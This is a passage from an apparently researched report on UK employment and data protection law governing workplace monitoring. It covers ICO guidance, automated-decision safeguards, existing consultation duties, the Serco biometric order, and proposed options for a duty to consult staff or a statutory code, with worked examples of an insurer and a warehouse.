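The ICO advises employers to seek and document the views of workers or their representatives early in planning, unless there is a good reason not to, and to record any such reason. Its guidance words this advice as a "should", which means the ICO expects it, and keeps "must" for legal requirements. An employer that ignores the advice without explanation would find its assessment harder to defend. But the law does not require employers to publish these assessments or show them to staff, so workers may never learn whether their employer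 recorded a reason, or what it was. An employer that fails to carry out a proper assessment can be fined up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The assessment is compulsory only for high-risk uses. The ICO recommends one for any monitoring, but an employer introducing an ordinary door badge could decide and record that the risk was low, in which case Article 35(9) would not apply.

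### Telling staff, and what staff can do about it

The insurer must tell workers about the logging before it begins, in terms they can easily understand, and tell them again when it makes changes. Covert monitoring is lawful only in exceptional cases. The ICO expects senior managers to authorise it, to have grounds for suspecting crime or gross misconduct, and to keep it as short as possible. A general suspicion about home workers would not justify hiding the software from 300 people.

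Individual workers can ask for a copy of the data the company holds about them. Because the company relies on legitimate interests, they can also object to the logging, but they must give reasons based on their own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that override those reasons. A worker who objects because the logging causes them substantial distress has a stronger case than one who objects on principle. National Law Review explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets people complain directly to the organisation, which must acknowledge and investigate the complaint. None of these rights gives staff as a group a say in whether the company buys the software.

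### When the software makes the decision

Different rules apply if the insurer lets the software decide what happens to people. Article 22 of the UK GDPR used to prohibit solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

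Article 22A puts the test of meaningful human involvement into law, and treats a decision as significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them to a similar degree. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use special category data, which need either explicit consent or a contractual or legal reason combined with a substantial public interest. The article also bars such decisions where the organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new lawful basis for purposes approved in advance by law.

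The safeguards in Article 22C apply to all other significant automated decisions as well. The employer must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers add to these safeguards, or specify what counts as meaningful human involvement, through regulations that Parliament must approve. Breaches of Articles 22B and 22C carry the higher maximum fine, £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

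Suppose the insurer's software deducts an hour's pay whenever it records too few keystrokes. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the similar example of a factory worker whose pay for each shift is set by an algorithm that predicts productivity. The ICO treats that as a solely automated decision with a significant effect, so the safeguards apply. They do not apply in another of its examples, where a human resources manager reviews clocking-in data before issuing a warning for lateness.

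The ICO says that for human review to count as meaningful, the reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. The review must come before the decision takes effect. Checking an occasional sample is not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. These criteria are sensible but would be hard for an outsider to verify, because a manager who approves 40 warnings in ten minutes leaves much the same records as one who thinks about each.

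Some employers may not realise that the rules apply to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated tools were probably taking solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The sample was small and covered hiring rather than monitoring, but employers using productivity scores could easily be just as confused about what counts as human review.

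The official advice also lags behind the law. The UK government's consultation paper refers readers to recently published ICO guidance on automated decisions, but that guidance, dated 31 March 2026, was a draft for comment and was still a draft in August. In July, the automation section of the ICO's monitoring guidance, *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools*, still described the old Article 22. An employer who relied on that section would apply stricter limits than the law now contains.

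The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) confirms that the draft will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take that code into account where relevant, according to a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). This code is separate from the one on monitoring technology that ministers put forward as Option A.

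Articles 22A to 22D do little to give workers a say before monitoring starts. They regulate decisions about individuals rather than data collection, and a worker can contest a pay deduction only after the software has made it. The insurer can also avoid the safeguards by having a manager genuinely review each case.

### Existing duties to consult

Two older sets of rules outside data protection law can require the insurer to talk to its staff. The UK government calls them "procedural and situational" and accepts that they do not generally cover the routine adoption of technology.

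The first set concerns health and safety. The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977 apply where an employer recognises a union. The Health and Safety (Consultation with Employees) Regulations 1996 apply to employees whom union safety representatives do not cover, according to *1996 regulations* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. Some workplaces fall under both. The insurer has no recognised union, so the 1996 Regulations apply, and it may consult its employees directly or through representatives they elect.

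Both sets of regulations require employers to consult "in good time" on the health and safety consequences of new technologies, according to Brightmine's *Employee representation and consultation Regulations*. The duty covers the planning stage and applies to small employers too. It is the closest existing rule to a general duty to consult on monitoring technology.

How far the duty covers keystroke logging is debatable. The software will not injure anyone, but stress is a health matter. Siegel and colleagues linked monitoring to stress mainly where workers received feedback, so employees have a reasonable case that the duty applies if the insurer plans to show them their scores. Even then, the insurer would have to consult only on the consequences for health and safety. It could consult on workload and breaks but refuse to discuss privacy, the accuracy of the scores or their use in disciplinary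 cases.

Enforcement is also a weak point. Safety inspectors, rather than employment tribunals, enforce the duty, and HSE's *Worker consultation* tells them to avoid being drawn into industrial relations disputes, which it leaves to the normal bargaining machinery and Acas. A dispute over keystroke logging could easily look like one of these, and an inspector is unlikely to put it ahead of a building site visit.

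The Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004 let employees ask for a standing arrangement under which their employer informs and consults them. The regulations apply only to organisations with at least 50 employees, and only after a valid request. In its consultation paper, the UK government describes the trigger as a request from 2% of the workforce but does not mention that at least 15 employees must make it. This minimum makes the effective threshold much higher in smaller organisations. In one with 50 employees, for example, 30% of them would have to make the request.

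| Employees in the organisation | Employees who must make the request | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | The regulations do not apply | – |
| 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 300 | 15 | 5% |
| 750 | 15 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% |

At the insurer, then, 15 people, or 5% of staff, would have to make the request. They can send it through the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that handles collective disputes, so that the company does not learn their names. But a request made when staff hear about the keystroke logger would probably come too late. The employer has three months to arrange for employees to choose negotiators, and the negotiations can then last six months. The regulations do not stop the company from installing the software in the meantime.

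The two sides can agree on whichever subjects they like, so their agreement might not cover monitoring. If they fail to agree, standard terms require the employer to consult, with a view to reaching agreement, on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how it organises work or in employment contracts. Software that allocates tasks by typing speed might well qualify, but a program that only records keystrokes probably would not.

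An employer that breaks an arrangement of this kind faces a penalty of up to £75,000, which goes to the government rather than the employees. The Central Arbitration Committee can order the employer to comply, but it cannot suspend or reverse what the employer has done. A large company that wants monitoring software quickly might be willing to pay the penalty.

An employer that recognises a union does not necessarily have to bargain with it over monitoring. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but monitoring technology is included only if both sides agree. Some unions have negotiated agreements on new technology, but they relied on bargaining strength rather than a general legal right.

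### Dismissal, discrimination and private life

Other laws limit what the insurer can do with its keystroke data. If it dismisses an employee for low activity, a tribunal can examine both its reasons and its procedure. The insurer would struggle to show that it acted fairly if it never checked whether the employee had been on the phone. Only employees can claim unfair dismissal, and in December 2026 most need two years' service, which falls to six months in January 2027. Sufficiently oppressive monitoring could also breach the duty of mutual trust and confidence, which is implied in every employment contract.

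The Equality Act 2010 protects a wider group, including limb (b) workers. An employee who dictates because of a disability will produce few keystrokes, and scoring them by keystrokes without allowing for this could amount to discrimination. In a similar example under data protection law, the ICO considers it unfair to monitor staff by their time in a case management system without allowing for work that disabled staff do elsewhere. Employers remain responsible for such results even when an automated system produces them.

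The Human Rights Act 1998, which protects private and family life, binds public-sector employers and some private ones that carry out public functions. A council that logged keystrokes would have to comply with the Act directly, but a private insurer would not. The Act's principles still matter to private firms because the ICO takes them into account when advising that people can expect more privacy at home than in an office.

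These laws do not require an employer to consult staff. A cautious employer may still do so, because staff can point out problems such as the dictation software before they lead to a claim.

### The order against Serco Leisure

Data protection law can restrict workplace monitoring when the regulator enforces it, as the ICO did against Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres for local trusts. On 23 February 2024 the ICO ordered the company, Serco Jersey and seven associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check attendance. According to the ICO's *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024), the scans affected more than 2,000 employees at 38 facilities.

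Serco collected the data to record when people arrived and left, so that it could pay them correctly. But it failed to establish a lawful basis or a condition for using biometric data, and the ICO also found the processing unfair (Slaughter and May, *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use*). The decisive problem was that Serco had not shown why it needed faces and fingerprints when ID cards or fobs would do (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICO Bans Serco Leisure's Use of Facial Recognition for Employee Attendance*). It also had not offered staff a clear alternative (ICO, 2024), so they had little choice but to be scanned if they wanted to be paid.

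The ICO gave the organisations three months to comply and to destroy biometric data they had no need to keep, according to Michalsons, a law firm. DLA Piper, another law firm, says the system began in May 2017, nearly seven years before the order, while Serco's spokesperson said the company introduced it nearly five years before the order. Either way, thousands of scans took place before the regulator stopped them. Serco complained that the ICO had known about the system for some years before acting.

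Serco also said that it had engaged with staff beforehand, that they had received the technology well, and that outside lawyers had advised that the law permitted it, according to National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*. This is the company's own account, and staff who thought their pay depended on the scans may have kept their doubts to themselves. If it is accurate, consultation did not prevent unlawful monitoring, because monitoring that staff support can still fail the test of necessity. Serco could probably have satisfied the ICO without consulting anyone if it had chosen fobs instead.

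It is unclear how often workers can expect the ICO to step in. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* states that in 2024 the regulator took "regulatory action" in one case out of 25,582 complaints. The figure comes from a campaign group critical of the ICO and covers complaints about every kind of data use, not only monitoring at work. The ICO can also settle complaints informally or investigate without a complaint. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, an employer that skips the impact assessment runs little risk of a formal penalty.

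### What an employer can do without asking anyone

The insurer's original plan is legally doubtful because log-on times would serve its purpose, not because it failed to consult staff. Suppose it adopts a narrower version that counts keystrokes to detect intruders on stolen accounts, stores no text and scores nobody. The company completes its impact assessment and records a good reason for not seeking staff views, perhaps that discussing the detection method would help an intruder evade it. It finds no consequences for health and safety, and no group of 15 employees has asked for a consultation arrangement. It can then choose the supplier, decide how long to keep the data, email staff an explanation on Friday and switch on the software on Monday.

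Employers have even more freedom with familiar tools. A firm that replaces paper timesheets with swipe cards will rarely need an impact assessment, so it usually does not have to record why it did not consult staff. If it has 40 employees, the 2004 Regulations do not apply. The collective redundancy rules would require it to consult only if it proposed to cut jobs.

The gap between the right to be informed and the right to be consulted is widest for people who are not employees. Data protection law entitles a delivery rider with limb (b) worker status to an explanation of how an app tracks and scores deliveries. But the health and safety consultation regulations and the 2004 Regulations cover only employees, so neither requires the company behind the app to consult its riders, however many it has.

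## How would a legal duty to consult and negotiate work?

Under Option B, employers would have to negotiate over planned monitoring technology but could usually introduce it without agreement. The UK government has decided little else about the option. In questions 46 to 56 of its consultation paper, it asks respondents about most of the details, including what should trigger negotiations and what the penalty should be for failing to hold them.

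The government outlines a lighter and a stronger model. In the lighter one, the employer gives relevant information to workers or their representatives, lets them comment, and records how it considered their views. In the stronger one, the law specifies what information the employer must give and a minimum period for the process, and the employer must negotiate with a view to agreement. Only the stronger model matches Labour's 2024 commitment, because the lighter one involves no negotiation. Other options in Question 46 are a duty that applies only when enough workers request it, a duty limited to employers with a recognised union, and no duty.

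Suppose a company employs 200 people at a single warehouse and recognises no union. Its pickers carry handheld scanners that log every item they collect, and managers want software that turns those logs into a productivity score for each picker.

### The redundancy rules behind the proposal

The government's main reference point is collective redundancy consultation. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* requires employers to consult when they propose to make 20 or more employees redundant at one establishment within 90 days. Consultation must begin in good time, and at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies.

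A company that cuts 19 jobs at each of ten sites can therefore avoid the duty. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds a second threshold, based on job cuts across the whole organisation. The UK government's *Factsheet* on collective redundancy says this threshold is expected to take effect in 2027.

The employer must tell the representatives in writing how many jobs it wants to cut, why, and how it will choose whom to dismiss. The two sides then discuss how to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number or soften their consequences. The employer must aim for agreement, but once it has consulted properly it can make every redundancy it first proposed.

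If an employer does not consult properly on collective redundancies, an employment tribunal can make a protective award, which orders the employer to pay employees for a set period. The tribunal bases the length on how serious the failure was. The maximum rose from 90 to 180 days' pay in England, Wales and Scotland on 6 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Your Redundancy Protections*. DLA Piper's *Employment Rights Act* says the higher limit covers dismissals on or after that date. The law sets no cap on the pay used in the calculation, according to Linklaters' *Changes to collective redundancy*. In an example from Mondaq's *Collective redundancies doubling of the protective award*, the maximum award for 30 employees each earning £25,000 a year has risen from about £185,000 to £370,000.

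Redundancy is an imperfect model for monitoring because it is a distinct event that most employers rarely face. About 3,900 employers in Great Britain gave notice of collective redundancies in the year to November 2025, according to the UK government. Employers buy and alter software far more often than they make collective redundancies, so a duty attached to every new tool would apply in many more cases.

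### Which tools would count?

The warehouse would first have to decide whether its software counts as monitoring technology. A productivity score clearly does. Tools that handle information about workers for some other reason are harder to classify, because the *Make Work Pay* briefing on Mondaq points out that the government's definition does not separate active monitoring from routine data collection. The definition therefore arguably covers a Microsoft Teams status light.

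techUK wants any policy to set intrusive or high-risk systems apart from software that processes worker data in the normal course of business, such as payroll and scheduling tools. It also asks for clear carve-outs in areas such as cyber security, where it says that openness about monitoring would help attackers evade it.

The case for excluding payroll software is strong, at least under the stronger model. A company that changed payroll provider to save money might have to hold an election and open negotiations, even though nobody's working day would change. The case for excluding scheduling software is weaker. Software that assigns shifts based on last month's output can determine who works on Saturday night, and the government set out to cover this kind of algorithmic management. A blanket exemption for scheduling software would also exempt this use, so any exemption would have to depend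 on what the software does with the data.

techUK is right about cyber security detection rules, because an employer that explained which pattern of log-ins sets off an alarm would help people avoid it. But the employer could tell representatives that it records log-ins, who can read the records and how long it keeps them, without revealing the pattern. The same records show who started work late. techUK describes the monitoring it wants to exempt as "focused solely on detecting threats and anomalies", and an exemption that kept the word "solely" would stop applying once a manager used the records to check timekeeping. Without that word, employers could label much of their monitoring as security.

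Even a careful definition may become outdated. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Workplace Monitoring Technologies* (2026), another legal briefing, notes that the first draft of the EU's AI Act, in April 2021, did not account for generative AI. The UK government is also concerned that a narrow definition could encourage employers to keep their monitoring just outside it. For instance, if the duty covered only continuous monitoring, a supplier could make its software check each scanner every ten minutes and sell the product as exempt.

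### What would start the talks?

Question 48 lists five possible triggers, and respondents could choose more than one. The table shows how each would apply to the warehouse's score, first if the company bought it as a separate system, and then if the scanner supplier added it as a feature in a software update. The last column shows how each would apply if the company bought new payroll software. The entries are interpretations of the questionnaire's wording, and an Act would have to define the terms more closely.

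| Trigger | Score bought as a new system | Score added by an update | New payroll software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new system | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if payroll counts as monitoring technology |
| New high-risk systems only | Probably | Doubtful | Possibly |
| Significant changes to an existing system | No | Yes | No |
| Use in assessing performance, discipline, pay or dismissal | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
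| A request from enough workers or their representatives | Only if they ask | Only if they ask | Only if they ask |

Payroll systems might count as high-risk because the government treats "sensitive data" as one sign of a high-risk system. Payroll records show who has been off sick, and some show who pays union subscriptions through their wages. Filtering by type of data would therefore not reliably exclude the tools that techUK wants excluded.

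The trigger based on use suits the warehouse better. It covers the score however the software is introduced, and it concerns the consequences pickers are most likely to care about. It would miss a canteen camera that the company says is only for security, although pickers might object to the camera more than to the score. Combining it with the high-risk trigger would cover the camera, provided it ran continuously.

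A duty to consult would be hardest to apply to updates. The government accepts that monitoring often arrives through pilots, updates and gradual expansion, and techUK argues that repeating engagement at every stage is not always workable. If the scanner supplier issued an update every month and each one required 30 days of talks, the employer would be in talks continuously.

Few updates would need a further round, however. In Question 50, the government asks whether only "significant" changes should start one, and its examples are a change in a system's purpose or in how the employer uses the system's outputs. Limiting the duty to changes like these would exempt bug fixes, but also some changes that matter a great deal. For example, the supplier might reduce the credit that a picker gets for heavy items. The score's purpose and use would stay the same, but people who lift boxes of tiles could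 drop from the middle of the ranking to the bottom overnight. To catch this, an Act would also have to cover changes in how a system evaluates people.

Employers could get round the problem by discussing updates at regular meetings with the same representatives instead of starting a new process each time. The government gives agreed review points with union or staff representatives as an example of good practice. This would suit a company that already has a staff forum, which the warehouse does not.

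It is also unclear whether a pilot would count as introducing the technology. The government recommends testing a new system on a group of workers and adjusting it in response to their feedback. If a pilot counts, the company must negotiate before anyone has seen the score in use. If it does not, the company could delay negotiations by calling the first year a pilot. Limiting the length of pilots would mostly solve this problem, but the questionnaire does not mention a limit.

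The duty would mostly not cover tools already in use, because it concerns employers' plans to adopt technology. A warehouse that started using its scoring system the week before the Act took effect would not have to consult or negotiate until it made a significant change. Of the five triggers, a request from workers could most easily cover existing systems, if Parliament drafted it to do so. Many employers already use monitoring technology, so this drafting choice could affect a large number of people in the early years.

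### What would the employer have to disclose?

The government says legislation would need to settle what information employers provide and when, but questions 46 to 56 don't directly cover what that information should include. The government's principles of good practice give some indication, since under them employers should explain why they want the technology, what data it collects and how the results may influence decisions.

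Representatives at the warehouse would also need to know whether the software treats a wait for a forklift as idle time, how it allows for heavy goods, and what score leads to a warning. The company may not know the answers if the supplier regards its formula as a trade secret.

Existing law offers two precedents, one more lenient towards employers than the other. An employer that recognises a union must already give it certain information for collective bargaining, but the 1992 Act lets the employer withhold anything it received in confidence or whose release would seriously harm the business. If the monitoring duty had the same exceptions, the warehouse could refuse to explain the formula, and staff would have to negotiate over a score they could not check. The redundancy rules are stricter. If a parent company decides on the job cuts and does not tell the employer enough to consult properly,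 the employer cannot use the missing information as an excuse. A similar rule for information held by software suppliers would push employers to get an explanation before signing the contract.

### Who would speak for staff?

Under the redundancy rules, employers without a recognised union can consult existing representatives, such as members of a staff forum, if those representatives have authority to speak on the subject, or they can hold an election for new ones.

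Under the 1992 Act, every affected employee can vote, and no employee can be unreasonably excluded from standing. The vote must be secret as far as reasonably practicable. The employer decides the number of representatives and how long they serve, which gives it considerable influence over the body it will negotiate with. If an employee challenges the election, the employer must prove it followed the rules.

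Most private-sector employers would have to rely on such representatives. The figures below come from the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026).

| Measure, UK, 2025 | All sectors | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who belong to a union | 22.4% | 48.5% | 12.1% |
| Jobs with pay set by a collective agreement, according to employers | 39.9% | 89.6% | 19.5% |
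| Employees whose pay and conditions a union agreement affects, according to workers | 26.1% | 58.7% | 13.3% |

Bargaining coverage is the better guide here, because a recognised union also negotiates for colleagues who have not joined it. The Department for Business and Trade explains in its technical notes that the two measures of coverage differ partly because the employer survey uses a broader question, which includes agreements with workers' committees. Some workers also do not know how their employer sets their pay. Neither survey measures recognition exactly, but in both, at least four in five private-sector jobs have no collective agreement on pay.

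A duty confined to employers with a recognised union, one of the options in question 46, would therefore cover most of the public sector and miss most of the private sector. It would also apply more often to large employers than to smaller ones. Collective agreements set pay for 56.2% of jobs at employers with 250 or more staff, but only 16.9% at those with 50 to 249, the warehouse's size band.

The share is about 10% among employers with fewer than 50 staff. The redundancy rules rarely apply to firms of that size, because they cover only employers planning at least 20 redundancies. A monitoring duty with no size threshold would apply to a café with six staff if it bought a till that records each server's sales. Electing a representative would be an odd way to find out what those six people think, since the owner could ask them directly.

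The government recognises that smaller businesses may lack the staff and expertise to negotiate, and says that any model should allow for employers of different sizes. It does not ask whether to exempt small firms in its questions on the duty. Exempting employers with fewer than 50 employees would be simple, and the 2004 consultation regulations already use that figure, but it would remove the duty where workers have the least representation. The Department for Business and Trade reports that 31.9% of employees in workplaces with fewer than 50 staff have a union presence, compared with 65.4% in larger ones. Applying the lighter model to small employers and the stronger one to the rest would be a better compromise, because a café owner can explain how a till monitors staff and listen to their objections without holding an election for representatives.

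### How long would it take, and what if representatives object?

In Question 49, the government asks whether the process should have a time limit. The options are up to one month, up to three months, up to six months, "within reasonable notice" or no limit. A maximum period protects employers from delay. The government's stronger model would include minimum periods, as the redundancy rules do, to protect staff from a rushed process. An Act could set both, for instance at least 30 days and no more than three months, but the questionnaire covers only the maximum.

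Question 51 then asks what should happen if the representatives still object. It offers these choices, and respondents could select several:

- The employer may proceed after considering and discussing the concerns.
- The employer may proceed only after replying to the concerns in writing.
- The employer should pause and set out alternative proposals.
- The employer should seek outside mediation, for example through Acas, before proceeding.
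- The employer should not proceed without agreement in specified high-risk cases.

Only the last choice would give representatives a veto. Under the others, an employer could introduce the technology as planned once it had completed the extra steps. A veto would be compatible with the government's outline of Option B, which would not require agreement "in all cases" and so could require it in some.

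The government does not ask what should happen if an employer breaks an agreement reached through negotiation. Suppose the warehouse signs an agreement never to use the score in disciplinary cases, and a manager uses it in one six months later. The possible breaches listed in question 54 all concern the consultation process, so they would not obviously cover a broken promise. Signing the agreement would not necessarily make it binding, because under the 1992 Act a collective agreement with a union is presumed not to be legally binding unless it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be. Agreements with elected representatives who are not acting for a union fall outside that rule, and their force would depend on what the new Act provided or on whether the promise had become part of employees' contracts. If Parliament wants workers to be able to rely on negotiated agreements,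 it would have to specify what legal force those agreements have.

### The warehouse under each model

Under the lighter model, the company might finish in three weeks. It sends everyone two pages on how the score works, holds a meeting for each shift, and takes comments for a fortnight. Pickers who handle heavy goods complain that they will rank below colleagues who pick cosmetics. The company would meet the duty either by adjusting the score for weight or by recording that it considered the complaint and decided against a change.

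Under the stronger model, the company would first need elected representatives. It decides on four, two from each shift, and allows two weeks for nominations and a vote. It then gives the representatives the required information and starts to negotiate with them. The government proposes no minimum period, but if the Act copied the 30 days in redundancy law, the company could not start using the score until more than six weeks after it called the election.

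The representatives ask for an adjustment for weight, a manager's review before any warning, and a three-month trial in which low scores carry no penalty. The company accepts the adjustment and the review but wants to issue warnings from the first day. Depending on how Parliament answers question 51, the company might have to explain its refusal in writing or go to Acas before issuing warnings. If the Act required agreement for high-risk tools and the score counted as one, the company could not launch it until the representatives agreed.

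Without a veto, the representatives' leverage would come mainly from their ability to delay the technology. A warehouse operator that wants to start scoring workers before the Christmas rush may well agree to a trial period to avoid a month of mediation. A company with no deadline could attend every meeting, concede nothing and still comply, as long as a tribunal accepted that it had tried to reach agreement.

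The company might also call an election and find that nobody stands. In redundancy cases under the 1992 Act, if employees do not elect anyone within a reasonable time, the employer must give each of them the written information but does not have to invite their comments. If a monitoring law copied that rule, the 200 pickers would have fewer rights under the stronger model than under the lighter one, which guarantees them a chance to respond. The law could avoid this by requiring the employer to consult staff directly when nobody stands.

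### Agency staff and platform workers

Suppose another 60 pickers at the warehouse come from an agency, carry the same scanners and would receive the same scores. Question 52 is whether the duty should cover employees only, employees and limb (b) workers, or everyone exposed to the technology who is not self-employed. If it covered employees only, the agency pickers would have no say. If it also covered limb (b) workers, their position could depend on whose workers they are, since their contracts may be with the agency rather than the warehouse. The third option would include them most clearly because it is based on exposure to the technology.

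The same choice matters even more for people who find work through taxi or delivery apps, who are typically not employees. The government doubts that companies could consult them properly, because they work separately and find it harder to join a union or nominate representatives.

That difficulty is real but easy to overstate, because a delivery company could send every rider in Leeds a ballot paper through the app it uses to offer them jobs. Deciding who should get one would be harder. In a redundancy election, everyone affected on the day of the vote can take part, and an employer can list them from its payroll. A delivery company would have to decide whether to include someone who worked two evenings last month and mostly rides for a competitor.

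Updates to the riders' app would also cause more trouble than updates to the warehouse software. The app that tracks riders also offers them jobs and may rate them, so many ordinary changes to it would alter how it monitors or manages people. Without a workable test of which changes are significant enough to require consultation, the company would either consult constantly or treat no change as significant.

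The government adds that platform workers already have the data protection safeguards on solely automated decisions. But the duty is meant to let riders as a group influence how the app will make decisions, which those safeguards do not do.

None of the three choices would cover people who are genuinely self-employed. Limb (b) status depends on doing the work personally, so a courier who is free to send someone else will often count as self-employed, even though the app would track that courier just as closely. Extending the duty to limb (b) workers would help many people in platform work, but it would also give companies another reason to write contracts that keep couriers outside the duty.

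### What would a breach cost?

Workers or their representatives would enforce the duty through employment tribunals. Question 54 asks whether they should be able to bring a claim when the employer did not consult at all, when it failed to meet a minimum requirement such as providing adequate information or time, or when it gave staff no genuine opportunity to influence the outcome. A tribunal could decide the first two largely from documents, but for the third it would have to judge whether an employer that heard staff's views and changed nothing had been willing to change its plans.

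The government suggests these remedies in question 55: financial penalties or compensation, an order to provide information, referral to a regulator, and an order to suspend or delay the technology until the employer has consulted properly. It mentions protective awards as an example but proposes no figure for monitoring cases.

Copying the redundancy maximum would produce a very large one. If the warehouse ignored the duty and a tribunal awarded each of its 200 staff £110 a day for 180 days, the bill would be:

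200 × £110 × 180 = £3.96 million

This sum counts £110 for every day of the week, including days off. The 1992 Act sets protective awards at a week's pay for each week of the period, so the sum implies weekly pay of £770, or about £40,000 a year. If a picker instead earns £110 for each of five shifts, weekly pay is £550, and the maximum for 180 days (about 25.7 weeks) falls to roughly £2.83 million. It would be about £2.61 million for a 40-hour week at £12.71 an hour, the adult minimum wage that DLA Piper gives for April 2026.

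A tribunal could award less than the maximum. In redundancy cases, it considers any steps the employer took to comply and anything that prevented it from complying fully, according to the UK government. A warehouse that held the election but cut the talks short could expect to pay much less than one that told nobody.

Even so, the redundancy maximum looks too high for this purpose. Protective awards go to employees the employer has dismissed or proposed to dismiss, who may be a small part of the workforce. A monitoring award could go to everyone the software scores. On £550 a week, each picker could receive about £14,100 without having lost a job or a day's pay. If the warehouse failed to consult over 20 redundancies, it would owe at most about £283,000, a tenth of what it could owe the pickers over monitoring. A maximum of two weeks' pay per person would cost it £220,000, which is probably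 enough to make a company of that size take the duty seriously.

Suspension would come closer to restoring what staff had lost, because they would have their say before the company used the score any further. It would also go beyond the redundancy model, under which a tribunal orders payment but does not stop the dismissals. The government seems undecided, since it writes that remedies could focus on procedure "rather than preventing the adoption of technology itself" but puts suspension first on its list of remedies. A tribunal would also have to act quickly. If the case took a year to reach a hearing, the warehouse could have issued hundreds of warnings based on the score by then, and the Act would need to specify whether those warnings remained valid.

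## What would a code of practice or guidance do instead?

Neither the statutory code of practice in Option A nor the guidance in Option C would make employers consult staff. Ignoring the code could still cost an employer money if a dispute about something else, such as a dismissal, reached a tribunal.

### How a code gets its legal force

Ministers can issue a code without a new Act because section 203 of the 1992 trade union act lets the Secretary of State publish practical guidance to improve relations between employers and workers. Under that Act's *Codes of Practice* chapter, the minister consults Acas, publishes a draft, considers comments and puts a final version before Parliament. If both Houses approve it, the minister issues the code and sets a start date. So far the government has published principles for a monitoring code but no draft, so choosing Option A would mean asking for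 comments again.

A breach of the code alone gives workers no claim, but under section 207, a tribunal hearing a case must take into account any part of the code that is relevant to it. The same applies in the ordinary courts, though the government does not mention this when it describes Option A. That could help a worker who sues over misuse of personal data, because those claims go to court.

Section 207A lets a tribunal raise an employee's award by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably failed to follow a relevant code, or cut it by up to 25% if the employee unreasonably failed to do so. It applies only to the claims listed in *Tribunal jurisdictions to which section 207A applies*, which include unfair dismissal, discrimination and unauthorised deductions from wages.

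It is unclear whether a monitoring code would qualify. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* limits the adjustment to codes that are "exclusively or primarily" about procedures for resolving disputes. According to the official notes to the *Employment Act 2008*, which created the adjustment, the Acas code on disciplinary and grievance procedures was the only one of the six codes then in existence that met this test. A code that tells employers to choose the least intrusive tool is not obviously about dispute procedure.

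The UK government describes the code's primary aim as reducing and resolving disputes, which looks like an attempt to meet the test. But in question 38 it still asks whether to draft the code so that it qualifies. The safest approach would be to write much of the code as a series of steps: the employer explains the tool, hears objections, answers them and reviews the results. Ministers can add new types of claim to the list by order, with Parliament's approval. Changing the test itself would take an Act, which would remove much of Option A's advantage in speed.

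### Keystroke logging with and without a dismissal

The government's example is an employer that logs keystrokes to assess productivity but does not clearly explain why, how it will use the results or how staff can question them. Suppose the insurance company with 300 office staff does this, then dismisses a claims handler for low activity, and she claims unfair dismissal. The code might help her win, because the tribunal could consider the company's failure to explain the logging when it decides whether the dismissal was fair.

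Suppose she wins £20,000, and the tribunal finds that the company unreasonably ignored the code. With the maximum increase, she would receive:

£20,000 × 1.25 = £25,000

This assumes that the whole £20,000 is a compensatory award, which covers losses such as missed earnings. Employees who win usually also receive a basic award, calculated from their age, pay and length of service. The adjustment under the *Employment Rights Act 1996* does not apply to the basic award. If £4,000 of her £20,000 were a basic award, the most she could receive would be £24,000.

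Tribunals can also choose a lower percentage. In the whistleblowing case *SPI Spirits (UK) Limited & Anor v Vladislav Zabelin* (The National Archives), the tribunal chose 20% and left out the basic award. The total came to more than £1.6 million, so the percentage can matter a great deal to a high earner. *Fire And Rehire Under The ERA 2025* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Howard Kennedy, notes that the cap on unfair dismissal compensation ends on 1 January 2027, so the percentage will soon matter in more cases.

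In many dismissal cases, however, a monitoring code might add nothing to the award. A tribunal can already increase the award by up to 25% for a breach of the Acas disciplinary code, for instance if the insurer never investigated or heard the claims handler's side. Section 207A limits the increase to 25% of the award and does not clearly allow a further 25% for breaking another code. The monitoring code would make the most difference where an employer followed a proper disciplinary procedure but had never explained the logging.

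Now suppose the insurer introduces the same logging and explains just as little, but nobody is dismissed, loses pay or suffers discrimination. The company has broken the code just as badly, but its staff have no claim in which a tribunal could consider the breach. They could cite the code in a grievance or complain to the data protection regulator. An employee could also resign and claim constructive dismissal, arguing that the company's conduct had forced her out, but she would be giving up her job for a claim she might lose.

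The code is therefore a weak deterrent. Most employers that break it would pay nothing. If one dismissed employee wins the full £5,000 increase, ignoring the code costs the insurer about £17 for each of the 300 people it monitored.

### The eight principles

The government would base the code on eight principles, which it calls its pre-consultation view of good practice. The examples in the table are the government's, and the last column compares each principle with existing law.

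| Principle | What an employer would do in practice | Compared with existing law |
|---|---|---|
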